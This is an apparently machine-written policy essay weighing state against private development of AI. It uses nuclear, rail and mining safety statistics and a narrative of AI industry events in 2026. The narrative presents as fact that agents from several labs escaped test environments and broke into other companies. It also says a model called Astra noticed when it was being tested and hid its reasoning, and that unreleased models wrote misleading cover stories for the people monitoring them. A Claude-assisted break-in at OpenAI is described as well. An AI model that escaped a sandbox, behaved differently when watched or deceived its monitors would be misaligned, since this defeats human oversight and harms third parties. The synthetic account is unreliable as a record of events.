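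Military purpose had a more distinctive effect on disclosure after an accident. The presidential commissions on Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon published their findings within seven and nine months. Britain withheld the full Windscale report for 30 years, and the Soviet Union gave a false account of Sverdlovsk for 13. Political systems explain only part of this difference, since Britain was a democracy. Other reactor operators could have used the Windscale findings in 1958. If a classified AI project discovered that a standard training method produced deceptive models, its government could likewise withhold that finding from the companies and foreign laboratories using the method.

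Some failures occurred under both state and private ownership. Planners in the Marshall Islands treated one lucky outcome as proof of safety, and people at Babcock & Wilcox who had the crucial warning did not get it to those who needed it. Regulators with an interest in an industry's growth were too lenient with both government and private operators. None of these problems depends on who owns the equipment, so nationalizing an AI company would not remove them.

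Private ownership had one advantage in these cases. At Bhopal, Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, an outside authority had the legal power to intervene, although it failed to use it well. No such authority existed at Windscale or Sverdlovsk. A government can replace a weak regulator after an accident, as the American government did in 2010, but it is harder to create one for a secret programme that the government considers vital. The British and American governments both left their own weapons work outside their reforms. A state AI project with an independent inspector would avoid this weakness, but neither country was willing to give its nuclear programme such an inspector.

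### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Researchers and politicians often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private developers play a much larger part in it, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, for example by explaining why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

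The most obvious difference between the atomic bomb and AI is who began the work. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (2026) pointed out that the American government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. A state AI project, by contrast, would have to take over a technology that private researchers invented and know best, and its officials would depend on those researchers even to tell them what was dangerous. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) observed that state origins made nuclear technology easier to control but did not prevent accidents. Two physicists at Los Alamos died in 1945 and 1946 after separate accidents with the same plutonium core.

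Rebecca Gibbons made a different objection in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026). The American military tries to keep nuclear weapons in its hands and prevent accidental or unauthorized detonation, a standard it calls "surety". AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. Gibbons thought this made misaligned actions hard to prevent. She also thought models as dangerous as some experts claim would deserve the same surety as warheads, but doubted this was possible. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked another company to complete a task.

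The commercial half of this objection partly supports a monopoly, because a state project would not need customers and could restrict access to its models. The escape does not support one, because it happened during internal testing, which a state project would also have to do. Gibbons herself called for oversight and regulation of every developer, and noted that chief executives have no democratic mandate, whereas voters elect the president and Congress can impeach him or her.

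A monopoly on AI would be harder to protect from copying than a monopoly on nuclear weapons. According to Ord, separating the right kind of uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Soviet spies stole detailed designs, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium and did not test a bomb until 1949. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* emphasized that a trained AI model is software. A thief who copies the model's weights therefore has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. According to a Foreign Affairs article that Minval Politika published in Russian in 2026, governments can also track nuclear material far better than the components of AI.

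AI Frontiers also argued that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the strategic value of AI increases gradually. This makes it harder to decide when a monopoly should begin. In 1946, Congress could ban private production of a few specific materials without restricting the rest of physics. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that governments should stop trying to lock down AI development and focus on norms, such as expecting companies to assess risks. Norms can spread as easily as software, but the private accidents suggest that they need an authority willing to enforce them.

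The mechanisms of failure in these cases depend less on the physics. Officials can hide a failed safety test on an AI model as easily as a reactor report, and a project under military pressure can skip a precaution whether the hazard is fallout or software. Secrecy may also do similar damage inside nuclear and AI projects. Hatz cited research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the early nuclear period, which found that secrecy can severely impair an organization's ability to deliberate.

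An unaligned AI would be harder to detect than any of the hazards in these cases. The operators at Windscale missed the fire only because their instruments were in the wrong places. An unaligned model that behaved well during every test could go unnoticed even in a project with better instruments, a full logbook and honest reporting at every level.

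## Statistical comparisons of public and private operators

To find out whether states or companies have accidents more often, researchers need accident counts from many similar sites under both kinds of ownership, which famous disasters cannot provide. Nobody has such data for weapons laboratories or AI developers, but comparisons can be made for power stations, hospitals, waterworks, railways and mines, which governments and companies both run.

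### Public and private owners under the same laws

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well public and private operators in the United States obeyed two environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants (11% owned by governments) and 1,009 hospitals (18%). For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people each, 89% of them public. They adjusted for the state, the year, past violations, the size of the facility and the wealth and ethnic make-up of the county.

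| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| High-priority breach, usually of a pollution limit | 20% more likely |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations in drinking water | 29% more |
| Any punishment for a Clean Air Act breach | 1% less likely (not statistically significant) |
| Fine for a Clean Air Act breach | 20% less likely |
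| Formal action over drinking water | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

Public operators therefore broke both laws more often, but the evidence that they were punished less severely is weaker and comes mainly from fines. The monitoring violations, such as taking too few water samples or reporting results late, are probably the best evidence of how well a utility is managed, because a utility that draws on a polluted river can break a health limit through no fault of its own.

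The gaps are also small in absolute terms. Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals had a high-priority breach in a given year, so a 20% increase is about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility that reports under the Clean Air Act, publicly owned facilities still had more breaches, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The main threat to the inference is that public and private operators may face different conditions. A public hospital, for example, may have to serve people whom private hospitals turn away, and county averages capture such differences only roughly. The bias could also run the other way, because regulators who are lenient with public bodies may also record fewer of those bodies' violations, which would make the true gap wider than the recorded one.

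Most of the public operators were also small and local. Towns, counties and local districts ran 302 of the 346 public power plants, and the federal government ran only 15. A national AI project would have far more money and expertise than a town's water utility.

Even if the gap carried over in full, it might matter less than the number of developers. In the earlier example, five companies each have a 5% chance of a fatal error. A state project with a 20% higher chance, or 6%, would still be much safer than the five together if their errors were independent, but slightly more dangerous if all five would miss the same flaw.

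### Reactors sold into a competitive market

Nuclear power resembles AI more closely, because the accident that matters most is very rare. When many American states deregulated their electricity markets from the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers (Davis and Wolfram, 2012). Almost all the sellers were also private companies, so the sales changed the owners' incentives but rarely moved reactors from public to private ownership.

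Before a reactor was sold, a regulator set the utility's prices to cover its costs, which limited the utility's losses when the reactor stood idle. The buyers sold power at market prices and lost profits whenever a reactor stopped. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. She found that safety improved after the sales, with fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers, even though the reactors were producing more electricity. She described the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are infrequent.

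The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether competition made reactors safer, but neither found that it made them more dangerous.

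Hausman's explanation for the improvement depends on the regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep an unsafe reactor shut, which costs its owner money, so the owner has a commercial reason to maintain it well. She warned that the result might not hold under weaker rules or at a plant about to close. She also noted that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, since they would not pay for all of the damage. American AI companies face commercial pressure but have no such regulator, so the reactor sales are better evidence for strictly licensed companies than for today's companies.

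*Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers some direct evidence on scrutiny. It reported that American reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events, even after many adjustments. But the length of a review is an imperfect measure of its quality, and reactors with long reviews may have differed in other ways.

### Railways before and after privatization

British Rail, a state company, ran Britain's main railway until 1994, when the government split it into about 100 organizations and began to privatize them. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans 2007) examined accidents from 1967 to 2003. Accident rates had been falling for decades under British Rail, so Evans extended that trend beyond 1994 and compared it with what happened. The table gives his results for the nine or ten years after privatization. He repeated these results in a review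 for the OECD.

| Type of accident | Expected from the old trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | 1,146 | 915 |

The private railway did better than the trend in every row, though only the first and last differences are too large to be explained by chance. The one bad result was 59 deaths in train collisions, derailments and overruns, when the trend implied 39.6. A single collision at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 killed 31 people and accounts for the excess.

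Some critics argued that Ladbroke Grove and the 2000 Hatfield crash would not have happened under British Rail. Evans thought this plausible but pointed out that British Rail might have had other accidents instead. Nobody can list those accidents because they never occurred, so judging by individual disasters tends to make any change of ownership look bad.

His own method depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued without privatization. If accidents would have fallen faster under British Rail, perhaps because of better technology, privatization did some harm that the comparison misses. The worst accidents are also few in number. Only 10.8 fatal train accidents were expected, with a standard error of 5, so the rate would have had to roughly double before the data clearly showed a deterioration.

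The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) reports a similar result for Japan, which privatized its national railway in 1987. Train accidents fell slightly faster afterwards than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Britain, *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) reports no fatal train collisions, derailments or overruns in the twelve years to 2019. This good record is weak evidence about private ownership, because a public body owned the track for the last part of that period.

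Regulation also changed with ownership. Britain's Railway Inspectorate had about 35 staff in the 1980s, about 70 on the eve of privatization and 200 by 2006. In some other countries, state railways had no outside safety regulator before the reforms, presumably because governments expected public operators to regulate themselves. Privatization may have been safe largely because governments stopped relying on self-regulation. Nationalizing AI could increase risk if officials decided that a public project no longer needed outside inspectors.

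Reviews of other industries reached similarly cautious conclusions. According to the OECD report, Elvik reviewed 25 studies of transport deregulation in 2006 and found no sign that deregulation had harmed safety overall. In 2007, Egan and colleagues searched more than 13,000 possible studies of privatization in wealthy countries and found only 11 good enough to use. These contained no robust evidence of more injuries, although one linked privatization and job cuts to more stress-related illness among staff. Egan and colleagues concluded that much of the debate had taken place "in an empirical void".

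### State and local coal mines in China

Chinese coal mining provides the most striking figures in favour of state ownership. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) cites earlier research that found death rates in small mines run by township and village enterprises were almost ten times those in larger state mines.

These mines differed in more than ownership, since the state mines were bigger and officials supervised them more closely. According to evidence at a 2004 U.S. congressional hearing, the Chinese government had some control over safety in large state mines but virtually none in small private ones. Many township and village enterprises were also not fully private, because they belonged at least formally to local communities. The tenfold gap is therefore partly a gap between large, supervised mines and small, neglected ones.

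The figures are also unreliable. Yang and colleagues collected 180 cases of concealed mining accidents, including at large and legal mines. After a gas explosion killed 36 miners in 2005, the owner hid 17 of the bodies in a neighbouring region with a deputy county head's approval. But concealment alone is unlikely to explain the gap in death rates, because state mines would have had to hide at least nine out of ten deaths for the true rates to be equal.

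China's official figures show coal mining deaths falling from 3.85 per million tons of coal in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, judged it almost certain that the data reflected a remarkable improvement. He credited economic development and changes in the labour market, but thought state policy was central to the speed and size of the fall.

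That policy included closing small mines and merging others into large state ones, much as a government monopoly on AI would replace many developers with one. The Chinese record shows that a dangerous industry can become much safer as it is concentrated, when the state knows which operators are dangerous and how to make them safer. But small operators have been hard to eliminate. According to Hou, a journalist at the Chinese news site Jiemian, the government has closed or changed the status of 90% of small independent pits, but many still operate as before.

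### Why governments struggle to punish themselves

Konisky and Teodoro attributed their results to the incentives of public managers and regulators. A company that has to install a pollution filter can often pass the cost on to its customers. The head of a public agency must persuade politicians to provide the money or to let the agency charge voters more, which makes obeying the law harder.

Public agencies also have less to lose than private firms from breaking the law. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close a town's only waterworks. Agencies often have political allies who can win them an exemption, and regulators who expect to lose have less reason to bring an enforcement case.

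The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, resisted two environmental laws when it built the Tellico Dam. After it lost a series of disputes with regulators and in court, Congress exempted the dam. Konisky and Teodoro quoted a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, who concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible" and suggested that people who want more regulation may do better to leave daily management in private hands.

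Part of this explanation would not apply to a state AI project. A government that considered the project vital would probably fund it well, so its managers would not have to skip safety work for lack of money, though they might still skip it for lack of time.

A national AI project would probably be even harder to punish than the public bodies in the American data. Most of those were local governments under federal and state supervision, whereas the project and its regulator would both answer to the president. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because one agency could not both promote and regulate reactors, but two agencies under the same president may have similar trouble. The regulator's best threat, closing the project, would also be hard to use, because suspending the only lawful project would stop all frontier development in the country while foreign rivals continued.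 If a regulator suspended one of five private companies, the other four could carry on.

State ownership has an advantage here too. A president can order a state project to stop, which is faster than fining a company or issuing a regulatory order that the company can fight in court for months. But this works only if the president learns of the danger and is willing to lose time in the race.

Governments can also penalize individual officials instead of the agency. China tied local officials' pay and promotion to the number of deaths in their area, and research cited by Yang and colleagues found that this encouraged officials to meet safety targets. It also gave them a reason to hide deaths. An official in a secret AI project whose career depended on clean safety reports could hide a failed test much more easily than a mine owner can hide many deaths.

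In *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Indiana University's press release about the American study, Konisky said that privatization could be a solution but not the only one. He also suggested giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help to follow the rules.

### Why these statistics transfer poorly to AI

All these studies depend on accidents or violations that happen often enough to count. Nobody can estimate the rate of AI catastrophes in this way, and a long run without one would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. If five companies developed frontier models for ten years without a catastrophe, and the risk stayed constant, those 50 company-years would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of almost 6% per company per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the five would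 cause a catastrophe in a given year is about one in four. But the risk would probably grow as the models became more capable, so the safe years would be even weaker evidence about the next one.

In other industries, researchers study the risk of rare disasters by counting smaller failures. Hausman could not measure the risk of a meltdown, so she assumed that it rises and falls with fires and emergency shutdowns. Such counts are hard to interpret, because an operator that reports many incidents may be careless or just conscientious about reporting. With AI, smaller failures could be unrelated to the risk of disaster. A model that conceals its goals may make few ordinary mistakes, and a developer could reduce those mistakes every year without learning anything about the goals.

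Mines and waterworks also have safety methods that are known to work. A utility that takes the required samples and stays within the legal limits is very likely supplying safe water, so its compliance record is a fair measure of safety. Frontier AI has no comparable rules. The American data suggest that a state project might be a little worse than a company at following safety rules, but either could follow every rule now available and still build an unaligned AI.

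## How private AI developers have behaved under commercial pressure

Many people who favour a government monopoly believe that commercial pressure keeps private companies from being careful with AI. By December 2026, the frontier companies had raced each other long enough for observers to test this belief against their safety policies, accidents and the few times they slowed down.

### The profit argument

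Suppose a company can either hurry its next model or wait. Hurrying raises its chance of being first by p, and being first is worth B to it. Hurrying also raises the chance of a catastrophe by r. The world would lose H in a catastrophe, but the company and its owners would lose only L. A company that cares only about profit hurries if pB is greater than rL, so it accepts any extra risk below pB/L, however large H is.

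Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a company bears little of the damage from a large catastrophe. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and being first would be worth another $1 trillion. If hurrying raises its chance of being first by five percentage points, it will accept up to five extra points of catastrophe risk. If it had to pay for all the damage, say $100 trillion, or roughly a year of world output, it would accept at most 0.05 points, a hundredth as much.

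Hurrying to release a model first benefits the company far more than its customers, who could probably buy a similar model from a rival a few months later.

AI executives have the same reason as anyone else to avoid a catastrophe that would kill everyone, but the profits from hurrying would go to them. They may also think that slowing down would not save them, because a rival would build the same thing anyway.

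That belief can lead even a company with no interest in money to race. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the example of a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If the company has a 30% chance of winning, staying in the race raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 66%, so dropping out looks like a mistake.

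The calculation assumes that the company's presence does not make the race itself more dangerous. If an extra competitor makes everyone rush enough to lower both figures by seven points, staying in gives 59%, and the company should leave. The calculation also supports staying in for any company that believes it is safer than its rivals, and all of them can believe this at the same time.

### Safety policies with a way out

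Companies' safety policies suggest that they are reluctant to bind themselves to safeguards their rivals don't have, as we would expect if the profit argument is right. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and what safeguards those capabilities require. When OpenAI introduced this version in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

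OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) paraphrased the clause as saying that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well. The paraphrase is blunter than the clause itself, which at least rules out relaxing safeguards without telling the public.

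The conditions are weaker than they look, however, because OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Staying more protective than a reckless rival is also a loose limit. If OpenAI's safeguards normally stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could let its rate fall almost to 50% and still keep its promise. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but once one dangerous system is available, a second may seem to add little risk, and the next company can then make the same argument.

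Other companies have reserved similar freedom. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without them. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The policy's third version, adopted in February 2026, dropped an older promise not to train more capable models unless the company could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Google DeepMind presented the safeguards in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that it might not adopt them unless others did too.

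These clauses make the policies least reliable in a close race with a careless rival, which is when the policies would matter most. There are still reasonable arguments for including them. A policy that forced the most careful company to drop out would leave AI development to less careful ones, and companies might never have adopted these policies if they could not adjust them.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into another company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

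Laws still leave the companies some discretion. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has one document for California's law and another for its own policy, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

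### Astra and the models that stayed inside

OpenAI showed limited restraint in its handling of a model called Astra in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, the company found that Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. The pause was expensive, and AI companies almost never make one.

About half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested, so it might have behaved well because of that. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

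This pattern fits the profit argument quite well. The company accepted several weeks of delay, but when the tests came back inconclusive, it took that as permission to proceed. A cautious regulator would probably have done the opposite. Still, OpenAI did not always release on schedule. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

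By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than anything they sold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the debates inside the companies. Many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

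Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Anonymous sources who talk to a journalist are probably more worried than their colleagues, and two dozen people are a small part of the two companies' staff. But they are not the only ones concerned. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research if necessary. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

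Mills's report is also evidence of restraint, since the companies had not released the models their staff were afraid of. Withholding the models protects the public from misuse but protects much less against unaligned AI, because the companies can still use them for their own research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company that withholds a model loses some sales but still benefits commercially, because it can use the model to build the next one faster, out of sight of customers who might complain.

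### Accidents and who revealed them

Several companies lost control of models during testing in 2026, so the problem was not one careless firm. KTVU listed the main cases:

| Company | What happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model broke into the AI company Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intrusion; OpenAI identified its model as the cause a week later, on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Claude broke into three organizations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
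| Meta | A Muse model broke into another company during a test run by the security firm Irregular | Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that had given the model internet access |
| Google | Gemini broke into three companies in May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal |

Anthropic's review is a point in favour of competition, or at least of having several companies. OpenAI's accident gave the others a reason to search their own records, and Anthropic announced what it found within nine days. Google's case shows the weakness of relying on companies to find and disclose their own incidents. Its incident was the earliest of the four, and Google disclosed it about four months later, when a newspaper asked.

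A company may also spend too little on security, because a theft would endanger people who are not its customers or shareholders. In September 2026, news outlets reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of a rival's model. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) treated the case as a sign of how vulnerable frontier companies are.

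Researchers used Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and, through it, OpenAI's internal code, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*. Claude Opus 4.8 had struggled to produce a working attack, but the researchers succeeded after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. The break-in took a few days of work by the AI agent and a few hours by the researchers. Their wider project, which also found flaws at Slack, Zoom and Meta, cost less than $3,000 in AI use.

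Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, reported that the intruders had gained access to many of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, but did not report that anyone had copied model weights. If three people could get this far on a small budget, a foreign intelligence service could presumably get further. Algorithmic secrets would help a rival catch up even without the weights.

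This is not good evidence that OpenAI was unusually careless. The researchers earned $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, and OpenAI then fixed the problems. A state project using the same commercial software would have had the same flaws and might not have invited outsiders to look for them.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, KTVU reported. The company is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit, but it now also has outside shareholders who can sell their shares if it falls behind competitors.

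Anthropic warned investors in its own filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, as quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. The warning shows that Anthropic expected caution to put it at a commercial disadvantage. It is not a sign that Anthropic intends to drop the measures, because a company has to warn investors about anything that might hurt them.

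A stock market listing also gives outsiders a prospectus, which a classified project would not publish. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in their filings, so these documents are more credible than blog posts. The critic at Tech Trenches, who otherwise scorned Anthropic's promises, believed the company had postponed a training run because the filing mentioned the delay.

It is too early to know whether shareholders will change the company's behaviour. Its shares rose about 7% on the day it announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about safety.

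### Asking for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

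Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei said some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. This is probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

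Elon Musk of xAI answered that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Hashim and colleagues reported that Altman later said pacing did not mean stopping. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Altman also promised to admit evaluators, while Musk proposed no policy. Meanwhile, the companies were raising huge sums to build more capable systems.

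Trump dismissed the warnings as a conspiracy against AI. David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI, argued more convincingly that the companies could slow down on their own because they build the most advanced systems. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and suspected that they were demanding a law first so that they could write rules that suited them.

Sacks was right that nothing prevented a company from slowing down. But if one did so alone, its rivals could take its customers, investors and researchers, so a company might sincerely want a law and still refuse to act without one. His suspicion is harder to dismiss, because limiting everyone's pace tends to keep companies in their current order, which suits the leader. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would provide more time without sacrificing commercial advantage. A leading company therefore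 gives up little by supporting a common rule, and its support is weaker evidence of its priorities than what it does before any rule exists.

However, some of what Amodei asked for would burden Anthropic. In November, he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on using AI to improve AI, and a wider mechanism for controlling the pace of development. Under the proposal, the government could block a model's internal use as well as its release. He also opposed shielding companies from liability for harm when they can show they complied with the law, which someone trying to capture a regulator would be unlikely to do. The proposal may get a hearing, since Democrats take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). According to Stanton, Amodei warned that nobody should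 trust big technology companies to regulate themselves.

### What six weeks bought

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described steps Anthropic was taking without a law requiring them. It had delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its model weights better and to work on alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It had also stopped the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improved.

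Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can improve existing models and prepare better training methods during the delay, and the next training run benefits from that work.

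On these figures, each week of postponed pretraining delays the danger by less than about half a day. The estimate also suggests that the sacrifice was smaller than Amodei implied, because a company that loses three days of progress keeps most of its lead. A company acting alone can therefore postpone pretraining, which barely changes when dangerous AI arrives, or it can stop its research as well and let its rivals overtake it.

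Rules on how companies use their new models seem to delay automation more than the pretraining delay does, because the wait applies to every new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wanted the law to require would, he estimated, postpone them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

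Lifland did not think even this was enough. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably an international agreement. A national monopoly could stop all American frontier research at once, which no company can do, but if the project is right, it could not do so for long enough.

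During the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security and monitoring and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If these changes last, they could matter more than a few days' delay.

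Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The company also kept launching products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models ten days before the stock-market listing. Anthropic probably gave up more in a longer delay earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely lost a good part of a lead of several months.

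### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, has outside experts grade AI companies on safety in its AI Safety Index. The table shows the overall grades from the index's two 2025 editions.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
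| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− |

In December the best companies got a C+ and the worst a D−. Four grades rose between the two editions and none fell, which is some sign of improvement. But no company earned more than a D in either edition for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, the category most relevant to unaligned AI.

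The graders relied largely on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a company can score well by publishing a lot. The grades, which also predate the break-ins of 2026, are better evidence of what companies disclose and promise than of how they act when a promise becomes expensive to keep.

Even so, Anthropic, xAI and Meta have widely different grades, though they compete in the same country under much the same laws. Commercial pressure cannot explain that difference, so leadership and culture must matter too. If a government merged these companies, it could raise all frontier work to the standard of the best or lower it to that of the worst. It might choose managers more for their military usefulness than for their safety record.

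### Has competition made the companies safer?

Amodei argues that competition can cause a "race to the top", in which companies adopt good practices to avoid losing staff and customers to a more responsible rival. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He wrote that once a few recruits have done so, the companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

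Soon after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise, which fits this account. Competition helped spread the promise but also made it harder to keep. According to thezvi, the evaluators have not received the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have valuable secrets to protect.

Amodei also acknowledged that the race to the bottom is real, and that a company does most to raise others' standards when it is ahead. The push to get ahead speeds up the whole field. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that both races are happening. Companies have copied each other in publishing safety policies and inviting evaluators, which is relatively easy and helps with recruitment, but not in slowing down, because a company that does so loses ground. Competition has probably lowered safety overall, because unaligned AI becomes more likely when capabilities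 grow faster than the knowledge needed to control them.

This judgement concerns lightly regulated companies, and it supports limiting how fast all companies develop AI at least as well as it supports a government monopoly. The executives and employees who complained about the pressure asked for rules and coordination, not for the government to take over their work.

The companies' conduct cannot show whether a state project would have done better, because no government was developing frontier models under the same conditions. The formula pB/L also applies to the leaders of a state project, with B as the military or political value of beating China. A government would count harm to its own people, which a company need not do, but it could still ignore harm to everyone else.

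Any such comparison would also be uneven, because victims, journalists, securities filings, bounty hunters and worried employees revealed many of the companies' failings, and classification would cut off most of these sources.

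## How governments have behaved with advanced AI

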